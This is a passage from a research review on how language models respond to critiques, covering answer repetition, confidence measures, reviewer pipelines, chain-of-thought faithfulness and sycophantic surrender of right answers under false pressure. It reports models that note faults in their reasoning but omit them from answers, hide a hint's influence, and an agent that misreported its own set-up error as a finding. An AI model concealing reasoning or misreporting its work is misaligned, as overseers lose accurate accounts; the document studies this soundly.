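If a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that two samples match is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the chance of a match rises to 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.815.

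Entropy, H = −Σ q(y) log q(y), measures how spread out the probabilities are, and it is zero when one answer is certain. The collision probability is at least exp(−H), because it is the average of q(y) over answers drawn from the model, −H is the average of log q(y), and the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. In the example, H falls from 1.03 to 0.39 (with natural logarithms), so the lower bound rises from 0.36 to 0.67. A model with low entropy must often repeat answers if it draws each one independently.

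A model needs a much more lopsided answer distribution to give the same answer five times than to give it twice. If the top answer has a probability of 0.5, all five answers match only about 3% of the time, and at 0.9 they match 59% of the time. If every failed problem had the same distribution, the top wrong answer would need a probability of about 0.93 to produce the 70% match rate that Liu and colleagues observed.

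The claim that reinforcement learning lowers the entropy of a model's outputs comes from earlier research. Training makes successful attempts more likely, which would explain the effect on problems the model can solve. It is less clear why probability would concentrate on a wrong answer. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, so the effect presumably carries over from other problems.

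The argument assumes that the solver draws every answer from the same distribution, regardless of its earlier answers and the feedback on them. It therefore explains repetition only when the feedback has no effect, and it can't explain why the feedback has no effect. If feedback that six is wrong does change the solver's distribution, the new one may be just as concentrated, but on seven. Low entropy leads to repetition only if the most likely answer stays the same.

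In the same example, suppose the right answer is the one with probability 0.2. Three independent attempts will include it 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). A solver that uses its history to rule out each failed answer will find it by the third attempt at the latest. If the 0.5 answer fails first, the chance of choosing the right one next rises from 0.2 to 0.4 (0.2 / 0.5).

Liu and colleagues prove that the best possible solver with access to its history does at least as well as the best one without it. This must hold because a solver can always ignore its history. But a real solver may do worse with its history if reading its own wrong answer makes it more likely to repeat that answer. A test could compare how often a model repeats itself across five separate prompts and across five turns of one conversation. Equal rates would suggest that the model ignores the history, and a higher rate in conversation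 would suggest that the history makes it more likely to repeat itself. Liu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Two measures of confidence

A solver might also repeat an answer because it is confident in that answer. Jiang and colleagues tested this twice, using different measures, and got opposite results.

The June 2025 version of their paper measured the solver's confidence in its first answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens, or exp((1/T) Σ log p) for an answer of T tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a confidence of 0.62.

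On five-digit multiplication, this measure of confidence predicted neither the final accuracy of the two Llama 4 models nor how much they improved. On GPQA, MMLU, MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, Llama 4 Scout's confidence predicted well whether its first answer was right, but predicted improvement poorly. The gains on GPQA were largest at moderate confidence. On the two MMLU tests they were fairly even, though somewhat larger at low confidence, and on TriviaQA they had no clear pattern. Jiang and colleagues concluded that overconfidence was not the cause.

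The measure is poorly suited to the question because it averages over every token, including the routine wording of the solution. If an answer has 200 tokens at a probability of 0.99 and one crucial token, such as the choice between two cases, at 0.5, its confidence is 0.987, compared with 0.990 without the doubtful token. A solver can therefore be evenly split on the crucial choice and still score as highly confident. Scout's scores on GPQA all fell between about 0.91 and 0.99, which left little variation to analyze.

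The revised version uses semantic entropy, a measure from research on detecting made-up answers. The solver answers the same prompt several times. The researchers group the answers by meaning, so that "six" and "6 sisters" count as one answer, and compute the entropy of the groups. If nine of ten answers to the Alice puzzle are six and one is eight, the semantic entropy is 0.33. If four are six, three are seven and three are eight, it is 1.09. Unlike the token measure, semantic entropy ignores wording and directly shows whether the solver keeps reaching the same conclusion.

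Jiang and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout on five tasks and found that solvers with low semantic entropy improved little. They took this as evidence that confident solvers resist correction.

Sampling the answers after the solver received the feedback weakens that conclusion. Suppose a solver answers six, a critic tells it that it has left someone out, and nine of its next ten sampled answers are still six. Its semantic entropy is low, and its next official answer will very probably be six. The measurement then partly reflects the resistance it was supposed to explain. Low entropy and repeating a wrong answer aren't linked by definition, since a solver that accepted the correction could answer seven all ten times and also have low entropy. But the link doesn't show that the solver was confident before the feedback, or that confidence caused it to ignore the feedback.

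Sampling the answers before the feedback would separate the two. The difference in timing may explain why the two versions disagree, since the token measure used the solver's first answer, which came before any feedback.

The way Jiang and colleagues measure improvement is also a simpler reason to expect some link between improvement and semantic entropy. They plot the absolute improvement, in percentage points, for each band of entropy, so a band in which the solver was mostly right from the start has little room to improve, however it responds to criticism. Measuring the share of the possible improvement that the solver achieved would be fairer.

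Both analyses used only Llama models, so neither shows whether confidence makes a reasoning-trained solver harder to correct.

### Familiar, complex and stubborn questions

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a model's familiarity with a question's subject affects how it responds to correction. Models usually do better on subjects that appear often in their training data, and they might be less likely to change their answers about them. The researchers used monthly Wikipedia page views for the people and things in PopQA's questions as a rough measure of familiarity. For Llama 3.3, they found no consistent relationship between page views and accuracy over the rounds of feedback.

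They then tried a more direct measure, how often Llama 3.3 got each question right in 100 attempts without feedback. Again they found no consistent pattern, but their figures contain more information than that conclusion suggests. The table below gives the gap closed, calculated from these figures, for questions that Llama 3.3 almost never solved without feedback and for all the others. The counts are of questions that it failed at first and later solved.

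| Task | Solved unaided under 10% of the time | All other questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 80% (45 of 56) | 79% (27 of 34) |
| TriviaQA | 74% (87 of 117) | 74% (14 of 19) |
| Five-digit multiplication | 72% (245 of 342) | 77% (36 of 47) |
| MMLU Pro | 67% (157 of 235) | 83% (119 of 144) |

If the solver mainly lacked skill, then even with feedback it should do much worse on the questions it almost never solves on its own. The difference is clear only on MMLU Pro. The critic's feedback also accounts for most of the improvement on these hard questions, since at a 5% chance of success per attempt, nine more independent attempts would close only 37% of the gap.

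The most telling cases are questions that Llama 3.3 usually got right unaided. On GPQA and MMLU Pro combined, it initially failed 67 questions that it had solved in at least half of its 100 attempts, and 8 of them were still unsolved after the last round. Nine independent attempts at such a question would all fail less than once in 500 times, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for these eight. Something in the procedure kept the model from an answer it normally reached, and a plausible cause is the presence of its earlier answers in the prompt.

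The temperature setting may also be a cause. Jiang and colleagues ran the Llama models at temperature 0 during the feedback rounds, so an answer could change only if the new text in the prompt changed which tokens were most likely. The eight questions are also a small part of the total. Llama 3.3 never solved 103 MMLU Pro questions during the feedback rounds, and it almost never solved 78 of those unaided either. A lack of skill may well explain many of those 78.

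To test the effect of complexity, Jiang and colleagues gave Llama 4 Scout 450 five-digit and 450 six-digit multiplications. It initially got 2.2% and 0.9% right, respectively, but then improved more on the six-digit problems, although they take more steps. This result counts against the idea that longer problems are always harder to correct. However, an extra digit mostly adds more of the same work, so it doesn't represent the complexity of a competition problem well, which may require a new idea.

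Jiang and colleagues also checked whether certain questions keep every model from correcting its answer. Few of the unsolved questions were unsolved by all three Llama models (only 1 of 141 on five-digit multiplication), and they took this as a sign that each model has its own weaknesses.

Such counts understate how much the failures overlap, because a model that fails many questions enlarges the total. Llama 4 Maverick finished GPQA at 96.5%, leaving 7 of the 198 questions unsolved. Llama 3.3 also failed 5 of those 7, although it failed only about 9% of all questions. If the two models' failures were unrelated, we would expect them to share fewer than one. Some questions are clearly harder to correct models on, even if another model can often solve them.

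### More variety in the answers

Forcing the solver to give different answers should solve the problem if repetition were all that was wrong. Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with Llama 4 Scout and Maverick.

The researchers first raised the temperature by 0.15 after each round, starting from 0. The answers became more varied, but accuracy barely improved. A problem with a numerical answer has many possible wrong answers, so random variation seldom finds the right one.

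The next experiment combined the rising temperature with rejection sampling. The software drew 25 answers, discarded those that had already failed, and picked one of the rest at random or, if none were left, one of the original 25. This worked better than temperature alone on both multiple-choice and open questions, but scores still fell short of the target.

The solver can get part of this gain without understanding the feedback. The software keeps track of failed answers for the solver, so each round becomes a new guess from a shorter list. The method shows how much repeated answers contributed to the shortfall, and they evidently explain only part of it.

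The remaining failures on multiple-choice questions probably come from solvers whose answers are extremely concentrated on a few options. After three different options have failed on a four-option question, the software will choose the last option if it appears even once among 25 answers (unless a reply has no readable option and counts as new). A solver that still fails after ten rounds has probably either not produced the right option once in well over 100 answers, or kept to so few options that three were never ruled out. Liu and colleagues attribute this concentration to single-turn training for reasoning, but here it would occur in ordinary models that had also received detailed critiques.

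Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definitive explanation of what happens inside the model. They suggest causal interventions, in which researchers change part of a model's internal activity and observe whether its answer changes. This could show whether the critique has no effect on the reasoning or has an effect that the earlier answer outweighs.

### Attachment to earlier work in 2026

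Research from autumn 2026 suggests that models also tend to stick to their earlier work on long, open-ended tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work and grades the results against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard. A low score alone doesn't show whether a model sticks to its first attempt.

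*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. Its results contained evidence of the mistake, but it interpreted that evidence to fit its existing plan. No critic had pointed out the mistake, so the case shows a failure to notice an error, and GPT-6 Astra might have corrected it at once if someone had pointed it out.

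Two studies give more direct evidence on the role of earlier answers. Both examined research agents, models that repeatedly propose a solution, receive a score and try to improve it. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Zaharia, 2026) found that progress levelled off as agents accumulated a history of attempts. The agents made fewer and smaller changes, and extra computing brought little improvement. This happened whether one agent worked alone, several worked separately or several shared their results.

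The remedy was to delete the history at intervals and restart from the best solution so far. On four tasks, including writing faster low-level code and training models, this improved results by up to 39% over a single agent and up to 15% over parallel agents.

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) observed that separate runs of the same agent often got stuck at quite different scores, each within its own family of similar solutions. A run that stopped improving had therefore not always reached the limit of the agent's ability. The paper's method splits a run into several branches at regular intervals. Each branch keeps the files produced so far but starts a new conversation, and after a fixed period the agent continues from the branch with the highest score. On 13 long research and engineering tasks, the average normalised score was 66.0% higher than with a single run and 44.4% higher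 than with the best of several independent runs, for the same amount of computing.

Each branch keeps the files and loses only the conversation, so this result suggests that the record of past attempts is part of what holds an agent back. That would fit the eight questions that Llama 3.3 could usually solve on its own but never solved with its earlier answers in the prompt. However, both remedies also return to the best solution found so far, and repeatedly choosing the best branch would help even if the conversation did no harm. Comparing these results with a run that is split in the same way, but where every branch keeps its conversation, would isolate the effect of forgetting.

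These agents were also improving solutions that already worked to some degree, with a score as feedback. When a solver has to give up a wrong answer instead, the old conversation contains both the mistake and the critique, so deleting everything would remove the critique too. Deleting only the failed answers might preserve the useful part, provided that the critique still makes sense without them.

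## Acknowledging a correction without acting on it

A solver may agree that its answer was wrong and then repeat it. In the revised version of their study, Jiang and colleagues asked solvers two yes-or-no questions after the feedback: whether they understood it, and whether they would update their understanding of the problem. Across all models and tasks, solvers answered yes to the first question more than 95% of the time and to the second more than 96%. The same solvers then failed to use the feedback on later attempts.

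In the printed example, Llama 4 Scout had to find the probability that a random point inside a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. It assumed that the points closer to the centre form a rectangle with sides half as long, and answered 1/4. The critic objected that the boundaries are slanted lines, the perpendicular bisectors between the centre and each corner. (Each bisector cuts a quarter of the rectangle in half, so the correct answer is 1/2.) Scout then said it had updated its understanding and described the bisectors correctly. Its second attempt also mentioned them, but claimed that they enclose a square and arrived at 1/4 again.

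Solvers answer yes almost every time, whether the revision that follows succeeds or fails, so the answer carries little information. Jiang and colleagues do not report asking the same questions after false or irrelevant feedback, a test that would show whether solvers say no in those cases.

The retry prompt also leaves out the solver's replies to these questions, so Scout's promise probably wasn't in its context on the second attempt and had no obvious way to affect the answer. Jiang and colleagues call the mismatch a failure of self-assessment, but it may show only that models tend to say yes when asked whether they have understood.

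### A reviewer pipeline and an open discussion

In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured what solvers did after a critique instead of asking them about it. They used 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems and gave every role to gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning-trained model from OpenAI, including the role of the evaluator, which compared submitted answers with the known ones. The critics never saw the known answers.

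The study compares two ways of organising criticism. In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, a solver writes an answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back with comments. In the open discussion, three copies of the model take turns discussing a shared answer. Each can approve it, reject it or propose a replacement, and the group submits only when all three approve. Both teams can submit up to three answers per problem, and the evaluator gives them a hint after a failure. A single solver without a reviewer gets the same submissions and hints, to measure how much the extra submissions help on their own.

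| Set-up | Solved at first submission | Solved by the end | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solver, one submission | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 |
| One solver, up to three submissions | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 |
| Pipeline | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 |
| Open discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 |

The pipeline's reviewer was more reliable than the discussion's, but its objections had much less effect. When it objected to an answer, the answer was wrong 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% in the discussion. In the table, an objection is justified if the answer was wrong and a false alarm if it was right.

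| Measure | Pipeline | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that were justified (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers that drew an objection (recall) | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Next answer changed after a justified objection | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Wrong answer repaired after a justified objection | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Next answer changed after a false alarm | 19.9% | 64.8% |
| Right answer still right after a false alarm | 92.1% | 70.8% |

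Uptake explains much, but not all, of the difference in repair. When the pipeline changed a wrong answer after an objection, the new answer was right 15.1% of the time, compared with 30.6% in the discussion. If the pipeline had changed wrong answers as often as the discussion did, but with the same 15.1% success rate, it would have repaired about 14% of them (0.935 × 0.151), about half the discussion's rate.

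The discussion also changed its answer after most false alarms. Later rounds presumably restored some of the right answers, since 70.8% were right at the end. The pipeline was somewhat more selective, changing its answer 1.7 times as often after a justified objection as after a false alarm, compared with 1.4 times for the discussion.

Review before submission repaired some answers and spoiled others, and its net effect was similar in the two set-ups. It raised the share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the discussion. We calculate from the published repair and harm rates that about 64% of the pipeline's answers were wrong before review, compared with about 41% of the discussion's. (These figures count retries, which are more common in the pipeline.) A good part of the discussion's lead therefore came from starting with better answers.

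In a smaller run with Google's Gemma 3 27B, a model without reasoning training, acting on more justified objections also did not lead to more solved problems. On 835 of the problems, justified objections changed the answer 9.2% of the time in the pipeline and 74.2% in the discussion, yet the pipeline solved 65.6% of the problems and the discussion 58.7%. In the same pipeline, the reasoning-trained gpt-oss-120b changed its answer in response to justified objections more than three times as often as Gemma did. But Gemma is a much smaller model, so the difference may not come from reasoning training.

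### How the rules affect uptake

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules of the two set-ups explain part of the gap between 33.6% and 93.5%. The pipeline delivers the reviewer's comments in a separate advice field, and the solver can write its next answer without using them. In the discussion, a critic can replace the old answer directly, and the change counts as uptake even if the model that proposed the old answer never accepted the correction.

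In one published discussion, the problem was to start with the numbers from 1 to 1,024, repeatedly replace pairs with their differences, and find which final values are possible. A peer called Mira proposed the even numbers up to 1,024. Another, Talia, correctly proposed stopping at 1,022, and the software replaced the shared answer. But Talia had already given that answer in a poll before the discussion began, so the group had to choose between two existing answers, which is easier than getting a solver to find its own mistake.

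Yang and colleagues also report a case in which the pipeline did not use a critique. The task was to find the largest starting value for which a certain sequence stays bounded, and the solver answered 1. The reviewer correctly objected that some larger values also work and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the pipeline still submitted 1. The right answer was 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, which exceeds the reviewer's value by about 2⁻⁴⁰⁴¹. Adopting the reviewer's answer would therefore have been uptake without repair.

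This objection also came at the end of the two review rounds the pipeline allows before each submission, so the solver apparently had no turn left to use it. If the 33.6% includes such cases, the limit on rounds explains some of the missing uptake. A version with more rounds solved 86.3% of the problems, but false alarms also spoiled right answers about twice as often. Yang and colleagues give no uptake figure for that version.

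The measure of uptake compares only final answers, so a solver that repairs a faulty step but reaches the same wrong answer is counted as showing no uptake. Any new answer counts as uptake, even one that has nothing to do with the comment.

### Requiring the solver to acknowledge the critique

An obvious remedy is to make the solver respond to the reviewer explicitly. Yang and colleagues reran the whole benchmark, instructing the solver to begin each revision with a sentence such as "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted ...". In another version, they dropped that requirement and moved the reviewer's comments from the advice field into the solver's main working context, next to the current answer.

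| Pipeline version | Uptake | Repair | Same wrong answer kept | Solved by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 5.1% | 48.8% | 85.2% |
| Acknowledgement required | 17.5% | 3.2% | 79.2% | 82.5% |
| Critique in working context | 22.7% | 4.4% | 69.8% | 86.3% |

(An appendix gives the last two uptake figures as 20.0% and 24.7%. The fourth column covers all wrong answers, including those the reviewer failed to notice.)

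Instructing the solver to acknowledge the comment cut uptake roughly in half, and the pipeline solved about 113 fewer problems. Yang and colleagues suggest that the solver could easily satisfy the instruction by writing the acknowledgement and still keep its answer. They limit this explanation to the wording they tried. An instruction to state what the comment changes in the solution, for example, would be harder to satisfy with a stock phrase.

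Putting the critique in the working context gave the best accuracy of the three versions. Uptake was higher than with the required acknowledgement but lower than in the original pipeline. The original is the more natural baseline, because the new version differs from it only in where the critique appears. Compared with the original, the solver followed justified objections less often but solved about 46 more problems.

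Yang and colleagues attribute this to a change in the cases the measure covers. If the new prompt helps the solver fix easier problems early, the remaining justified objections concern harder ones, so uptake falls even though the system as a whole does better. That is possible, but it also means that the three versions' uptake figures cover different sets of problems.

They call their evidence directional, meaning that it suggests presenting critique more directly helps but does not establish the cause. The working-context version could help because of the text's format or because the solver gives more weight to comments that do not come from a separate role. The open discussion fits the same trend, but its prompts, memory and approval rules also differ from the pipeline's. Final accuracy rises from the original pipeline (85.2%) to the working-context version (86.3%) to the discussion (89.2%),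 but uptake does not rise steadily across the three, so even "directional" is too strong a description for uptake.

### Noticing a problem and leaving it out of the answer

A model's words and actions can also differ within a single response. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested whether models notice faulty assumptions in requests for recommendations. (This is a different Chen from the one in the verbal-critique study.) Nobody criticises the model's work in these tests, so they provide only indirect evidence about how models respond to correction.

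The researchers had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview write requests for films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books, and plant one fault in each. A request might contradict the user's history or depend on information missing from the catalogue. After the researchers removed flawed and duplicate requests, 4,623 remained. They could compare the chain of thought with the final answer for seven reasoning-trained models. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, the model identified the fault in its chain of thought but did not mention it in its answer. That is 21% of all responses, and about 27% of those in which the model identified the fault in its chain of thought. The rate ranged from 20% for GPT-5.5 to 31% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

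Some of these omissions are defensible. The rate was 73% for requests that merely left something out, such as one from a shopper who asks which of two weight benches will hold "my weight and the plates I'm using" without giving a number. The catalogue lists a 600-pound limit for one bench and no limit for the other, so a model could notice the missing number and still sensibly recommend the first. Without these requests, the rate falls to about 19%. Chen and colleagues used three language models to judge whether each text had identified the fault. People who checked a sample of final answers agreed with the models' judgement 95% of the time.

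Even 19% shows that a chain of thought can contain a correct objection that the model never passes on to the user. A solver could in principle do something similar with a critic's comment, accepting it while reasoning and then writing an answer that ignores it. A comment could also change the answer while the reasoning gives some other explanation for the change.

### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

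A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. Because that process is hard to observe, tests usually look for contradictions in behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives an example in which a model is asked whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. It answers no to both and supports each answer with plausible reasoning. Passing such a test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model can be consistent and still misreport how it reached its answer.

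It is hard to find direct tests of whether a model's chain of thought mentions a critique that changed its answer. The closest test, in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), used hints instead of critiques. It added cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the model switched to the suggested option. R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of these cases, and the ordinary DeepSeek model in 7%. Reasoning training seems to make models much more likely to disclose outside influence, although R1 still omitted it in about two-fifths of cases.

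A critique differs from such a cue in ways that could raise or lower the figure. It arrives after the solver has answered, and it usually contains reasons that the solver can adopt. A solver that works through those reasons may not need to mention the critic, so failing to mention the critic would be weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than failing to mention the professor's opinion.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of chains of thought in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. After statements about what the answer was based on were removed, these pairs were still 96% as similar as pairs that reached the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. The results suggest that models can reverse a conclusion without redoing the reasoning behind it. But text similarity is a crude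 measure. In the Alice puzzle, a chain that counts six sisters and one that adds Alice to make seven could share nearly every word.

Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues argue that models' tendency to ignore correct solutions also casts doubt on chains of thought as transparent indicators of their reasoning. The tendency alone does not show this, because even if a model reasons badly when it expresses doubt about a correct solution and then rejects it, its chain of thought may report the rejection accurately.

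### What would count as faithful uptake

A model that changes its answer may not have acted on the correction, because it may have treated "that is wrong" as an order to write something else. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that did this. When told that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were, it gave up 22 to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Feedback prompts also made the model recheck its reasoning more often without improving its accuracy, so visible reconsideration doesn't show that a model has acted on a correction either.

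In faithful uptake, the solver's response depends on the content of the critique. Suppose a critic tells the solver in the Alice puzzle that Alice is also her brother's sister. The solver should add Alice to the count, change its answer from six to seven, and give the added sister as the reason. A solver that thanks the critic but repeats six has only acknowledged the comment, and one that reaches seven by guessing again has corrected its answer without using the comment. A solver that examines a comment, finds it mistaken and explains why has also responded faithfully, even if its answer stays the same.

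An experiment could separate these cases by keeping the first answer fixed and varying the critique. One copy of the solver would receive the real critique, another only "that is wrong", and a third a critique of a step that was already correct. If all three change their answers in the same way, the content of the critique made no difference, whatever appears in their chains of thought.

The reasoning would need a separate check. Xiong and colleagues gave a grading model the original question, the misleading step they had inserted, an explanation of what was wrong with it, and the reasoning that followed, and used it to label whether that reasoning openly corrected the step or carried on. Researchers could adapt this method to critiques by labeling whether the new chain of thought adopts the comment, rejects it with a reason, or ignores it, and then comparing that label with whether and how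 the answer changed.

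## Keeping a right answer when the criticism is wrong

A solver that changed its answer after every objection would have perfect uptake, but it would also lose every right answer that a critic mistakenly challenged. Yang and colleagues' pipeline rarely acted on justified objections, but it still had the right answer after 92% of false alarms, compared with 71% for the open discussion.

### Four transitions

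Comparing a solver's answers before and after criticism gives four possible transitions:

| First answer | Next answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The solver repaired its answer |
| Right | Wrong | The solver gave up a right answer |
| Right | Right | The solver kept a right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | The solver kept its mistake or made a new one |

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcomes of criticism into correction, sycophancy, robustness and boundary. It points out that final accuracy hides these outcomes because newly corrected answers and newly lost ones can cancel out.

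Some tests, like those of Jiang and colleagues and of Zhang and Kothari, return only the solver's wrong answers to it, so they cannot measure how often it abandons a right one.

### How much should an objection count?

Suppose a solver is 80% sure of its answer, and its critic objects to 90% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. In 100 such cases, 80 answers are right and 20 are wrong. The critic objects to 16 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones, so an answer that draws an objection is right in 16 cases out of 34. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

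P(right | objection) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47

A solver that abandoned all 34 answers would lose the 16 right ones. Even if it then corrected half of the other 18, its accuracy would fall from 80% to 73%.

Even if its answer has only a 47% chance of being right, the solver may do best to keep it. On a question with four options, the other three share the remaining 53%, or less than 18% each on average, so the solver should switch only if the criticism or its own rechecking favours one of them. On a question with two options, the other option has a 53% chance of being right, so the solver should switch.

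If the critic never objects to a right answer, the top of the fraction is zero, and an objection should lower the solver's confidence from 80% to zero. The critic in the friction study commented only on wrong answers, but the solver could take that into account only if it had that information. Jiang and colleagues describe the retry prompt without mentioning any statement about the critic's reliability. If the prompt contained none, the solver had to estimate how far to trust the comments.

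Some resistance may therefore have been reasonable. A solver that was 99% sure of its answer, and assumed its critic was as fallible as the one above, should still be about 96% sure after one objection. Four independent objections would bring it down to 19%. Ten comments from one critic on the same answer are not independent, but they should still lower the solver's confidence if they give new reasons it can check. Justified doubt doesn't explain cases like Llama 4 Scout's, where the solver accepted the critique of its answer to the rectangle problem and then gave the same answer again. Telling the solver in a rerun that the critic has seen the right answer would show how much of the resistance came from doubt about the critic.

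In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) told models how reliable their adviser was. Each model chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city. A second prompt then showed it another model's choice and that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. This adviser was fictitious, so the experimenters could make it agree or disagree. By Bayes' rule, if a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should drop to 63% and it should keep its answer.

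The models departed from this rule in two opposite ways. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the second prompt hid its first answer, but only 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed it. This supports the suspicion that earlier answers in the prompt hinder a solver. But the models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers, compared with advice that agreed. Kumaran and colleagues also found the tendency to keep a visible answer in GPT-4o and the reasoning-trained o1-preview, although they tested o1-preview on only 150 questions per condition.

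### False objections to right answers

Research on this problem began with models without reasoning training. In *Ask Again, Then Fail*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 "Are you sure?" after it gave right answers to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 22.0%. They challenged only right answers, so a model that never changed its answers would have had the best possible result.

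Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, ran a longer version of this test on nine models they class as reasoning models, using 700 four-option questions on general knowledge and academic subjects. They followed each right answer with eight challenges in random order, none of which gave any evidence. Some challenges only expressed doubt, while others suggested a wrong answer, insulted the model, or claimed that an expert or most people disagreed.

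| Model | Right at first | Gave up at least once | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 30 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 | 5.7% |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 39 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 76 | 13.2% |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 92 | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 103 | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 128 | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 260 | 40.4% |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 | 52.3% |

Many of these losses were temporary. In 173 of Claude's 347 cases, it gave wrong answers for at least two rounds and then returned to the right one. Averaged over the eight rounds, seven of the nine models were right 95 to 99% of the time. The other two, R1 (89.9%) and Claude (86.3%), were right less often than GPT-4o (91.3%), the ordinary model used for comparison. On a second score, which penalises early changes more, R1 narrowly beat GPT-4o but Claude did not.

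Some models were more accurate in the extra rounds than on their first answers. GPT-5.1, for instance, went from 82.6% to 98.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that these models used the extra rounds to correct their own errors, but those rounds apparently covered only questions the model had answered correctly at first, so there were no initial errors to correct.

Reasoning-trained models clearly beat GPT-4o in seven of nine comparisons, which suggests that they are usually firmer, but GPT-4o is older than all of them and is not a matched counterpart to any. Claude's result may not reflect long reasoning, because the study used default settings and extended thinking, which is optional in Claude models, may have been off.

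Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge against every model. Claims of expertise had the least effect overall. Li and colleagues also estimated confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. This confidence averaged 93.5% but hardly predicted whether the answer was right (correlation 0.07), so it gives a solver a poor starting point for the Bayesian calculation.

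Results on questions about images are less favourable. In *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2025) told o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash that their correct answers were wrong, using three benchmarks that include diagrams and charts. Accuracy dropped by 25 to 29% on average. Rereading a chart may be a less reliable check than redoing a calculation, which could make a false denial harder to reject.

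In debates about opinions, reasoning models again appear firm, but so do some ordinary ones. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that o3-mini held its position for an average of 4.97 turns out of 5, and the ordinary Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct for 4.90. R1 was also firmer than the ordinary models in these debates, but it gave up 40% of its right answers in Li and colleagues' test, so holding an assigned side in a debate is evidently different from defending a correct answer.

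### Thinking on and off under pressure

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, made a cleaner comparison by using one model, Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought. They gave both modes the same questions and eight rounds of pressure without evidence. When a final answer first went wrong, they had a model read the chain of thought, or the written explanation if thinking was off, to see which answer the reasoning led to.

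| Questions | Thinking | Right answers given up at least once | Reasoning still right at the first change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| General knowledge | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| MMLU Pro | On | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| MMLU Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% |

Thinking cut the losses by more than half. As with Claude 3.7's two modes, this effect comes from writing a long chain of thought, not from reasoning training.

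In about half of the remaining cases where a model gave up a right answer, its chain of thought still supported that answer. When a user asked "Are you sure?" about the location of tonsil tissue, Qwen3 worked through the options again, concluded that C was right, and then answered D. GPT-4o checked 100 cases of this kind and judged that the chain of thought supported the right answer in 86 and reached no clear conclusion in 13.

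Li and colleagues argue that reasoning creates this gap, but the percentages exaggerate the effect because thinking also reduces the total number of losses. On the general-knowledge questions, the share of initially right answers lost because the final answer contradicted sound reasoning rose from 3.9% with thinking off to 6.1% with it on (0.120 × 0.507). All other losses fell from 26.2% to 5.9%. Thinking mostly helped keep the reasoning itself sound, although slightly more answers contradicted it.

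The researchers tried regenerating the answer to match the chain of thought whenever the two disagreed. This lowered final accuracy by 2.6 points on general knowledge and 1.7 on MMLU Pro. They attribute the failure to the chains, which mention both the right answer and the user's wrong one when the user applies pressure.

### True and false criticism of the same model

None of these pressure tests shows whether a model that keeps its right answer against wrong criticism would also reject a valid correction. A few studies have tested the same models with both kinds of feedback.

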